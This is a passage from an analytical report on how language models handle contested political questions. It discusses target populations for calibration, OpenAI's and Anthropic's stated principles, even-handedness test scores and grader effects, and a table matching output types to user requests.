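Where a model does need to match a population, someone has to choose which population. In the midterm study, a target based on the whole country would divide fairly evenly between the two parties, while a target based on each district would often be lopsided. The models matched neither target. In heavily Republican districts, GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 cases, and in heavily Democratic districts, Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72.

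A company could also use the opinions of its own customers, of all adults in the countries where it operates, or of people with relevant expertise. Customers are a natural choice for a commercial product, but they may be younger or richer than the public. People who dislike the product's answers may also leave, in which case the company would be matching a population that those answers had helped select.

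Public opinion also changes over time. If support for a policy rises by two points a year, a model trained on a three-year-old survey and used for two more years will end up ten points behind. But a historian who wants to simulate voters from 1975 needs a survey from that time. Any claim that a model is distributionally calibrated should therefore specify a date as well as a population.

Choosing between a single answer and a spread of answers is harder when some of the answers are prejudiced. Suppose 20% of respondents agree with a demeaning statement about an ethnic group. A model that sampled from the survey would agree with the statement for about one in five users who asked, including members of that group. But a researcher estimating how often landlords would turn away applicants from the group needs a simulation that keeps the prejudice, because removing it would make the estimate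 too low.

In most conversations, a model can avoid this conflict by reporting the opinion instead of expressing it. "About a fifth of respondents agreed with this statement" is accurate, and the model isn't insulting the reader by saying it. If a developer filters prejudiced answers out of a sampled distribution, the remaining shares no longer describe the population, and the developer should say so.

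People have to make these choices, whatever the training method. In stance-distribution matching, for example, the developer sets the desired share of each stance. OpenAI says it seeks public input on its models' defaults through feedback forms, listening sessions and opinion surveys it calls collective alignment. It reasons that defaults are powerful and that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone. Consultation makes the choice more open, but the result still depends on who takes part and how the company weighs their answers.

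### What developers say they want

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, reorganizes it around five values: models should serve what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, support human agency and take care in their work. Human agency bears most directly on contested questions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

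The new Spec also limits how far a model should act on guesses about a person. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against a model "substituting its own judgment" by privately deciding what someone really wants. The model may raise consequences the user has overlooked and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as the user's decision. On the income question, this would favour explaining the trade-offs over recommending a policy the model predicts the user would come to support.

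Newsroom America reports that a new subsection also explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of people's preferences. Both instructions are reasonable, but they conflict when the remembered preference is political. Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

OpenAI (2025) distinguishes root-level rules, for behaviour that should be uniform, from defaults that users or developers can override. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, users could override defaults such as taking an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. In a separate announcement, OpenAI said it encouraged thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions without promoting an agenda.

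Anthropic describes a document called Claude's constitution as the final authority on its vision for Claude, but concedes that the model's behaviour may not always match it. In an update on its election safeguards, Anthropic says it trains Claude to follow the constitution's principle of treating political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour. The company wants replies that help people reach their own conclusions.

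Part of preference fine-tuning rewards responses that reflect chosen values and traits. Reward-based tuning suits this purpose well because the same narrowing of outputs that removes minority opinions can also make a model give balanced replies reliably.

Anthropic has supplemented training with written instructions that accompany every conversation. In 2025 it used them to tell Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, according to Fortune (2025). It also asked Claude to be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", that is, to state an opposing view so well that its supporters would accept it as their own. These instructions combine a neutral default with steerability.

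### What the even-handedness tests measure

Anthropic's test of political even-handedness gives a model paired prompts from opposing viewpoints and has another model compare the replies. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. It adds that OpenAI's own testing a month earlier found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any earlier OpenAI model.

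Newer Claude models score higher on even-handedness. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave three Claude 5.5 models a score of 99%. The site, which is machine-run, also tested two of these models on 36 pairs of mirror-image prompts, and a judge from outside Anthropic rated 34 to 36 pairs even-handed. With so few pairs, even a perfect result is compatible with a true rate of about 92%.

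The choice of grader affects the scores. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares two grader models, Claude and one other. Claude marked some pairs as failing even though both sides had received helpful answers, because one answer was clearer or more persuasive. Anthropic suggests that Claude gave more weight than the other grader to whether the two answers were comparable in substance and presentation.

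A high score shows that a model helps opposing sides about equally well when they ask for help. It doesn't show what the model says to someone who takes no side, or which side it picks when it has to choose. Grok 4 scored 96% in 2025, and Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of forced choices in 2026. These are different versions, but a single model could produce both results. Paired prompts also reduce a dispute to two sides, so a test that compared a higher minimum wage with tax cuts would not detect that a model never mentioned job training or a basic income.

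### Matching the output to the question

Both companies' stated aims are closer to a balanced default that users can steer than to opinions given in proportion to survey results. This seems right for ordinary conversation, because it gives each user the range of views without depending on a random draw or a guess about the user's politics. The table sets out other uses of the same model that need a different kind of output.

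| What the user wants | Suitable output | What should vary between replies |
|---|---|---|
| A settled fact, including one that the public disputes | The correct answer, with evidence and any remaining doubt | Wording only |
| A forecast or an uncertain fact | Probabilities, or the best answer with a stated confidence | Wording only |
| An answer to an ambiguous question | The main interpretations, or a request for clarification | Wording only |
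| Guidance on a contested question | The reasonable views and their trade-offs in one reply | Order, examples and evidence |
| The case for one side | That side's best argument, without false claims | Arguments and style |
| What a population thinks | Estimated percentages, with the population and date | Wording only |
| Simulated survey respondents | One answer per draw, in the population's shares, with prejudices intact | The opinions themselves |
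| Stories, jokes or ideas | Original work that fits the request | Content and style |
| A decision under fixed rules, such as eligibility for a benefit | The same decision for the same relevant facts | Wording only |
| Personal advice | Options that fit the user's stated needs and goals | Content, as the user's circumstances differ |
| Dangerous instructions | A refusal every time, with safe help where possible | Wording and the safe help offered |
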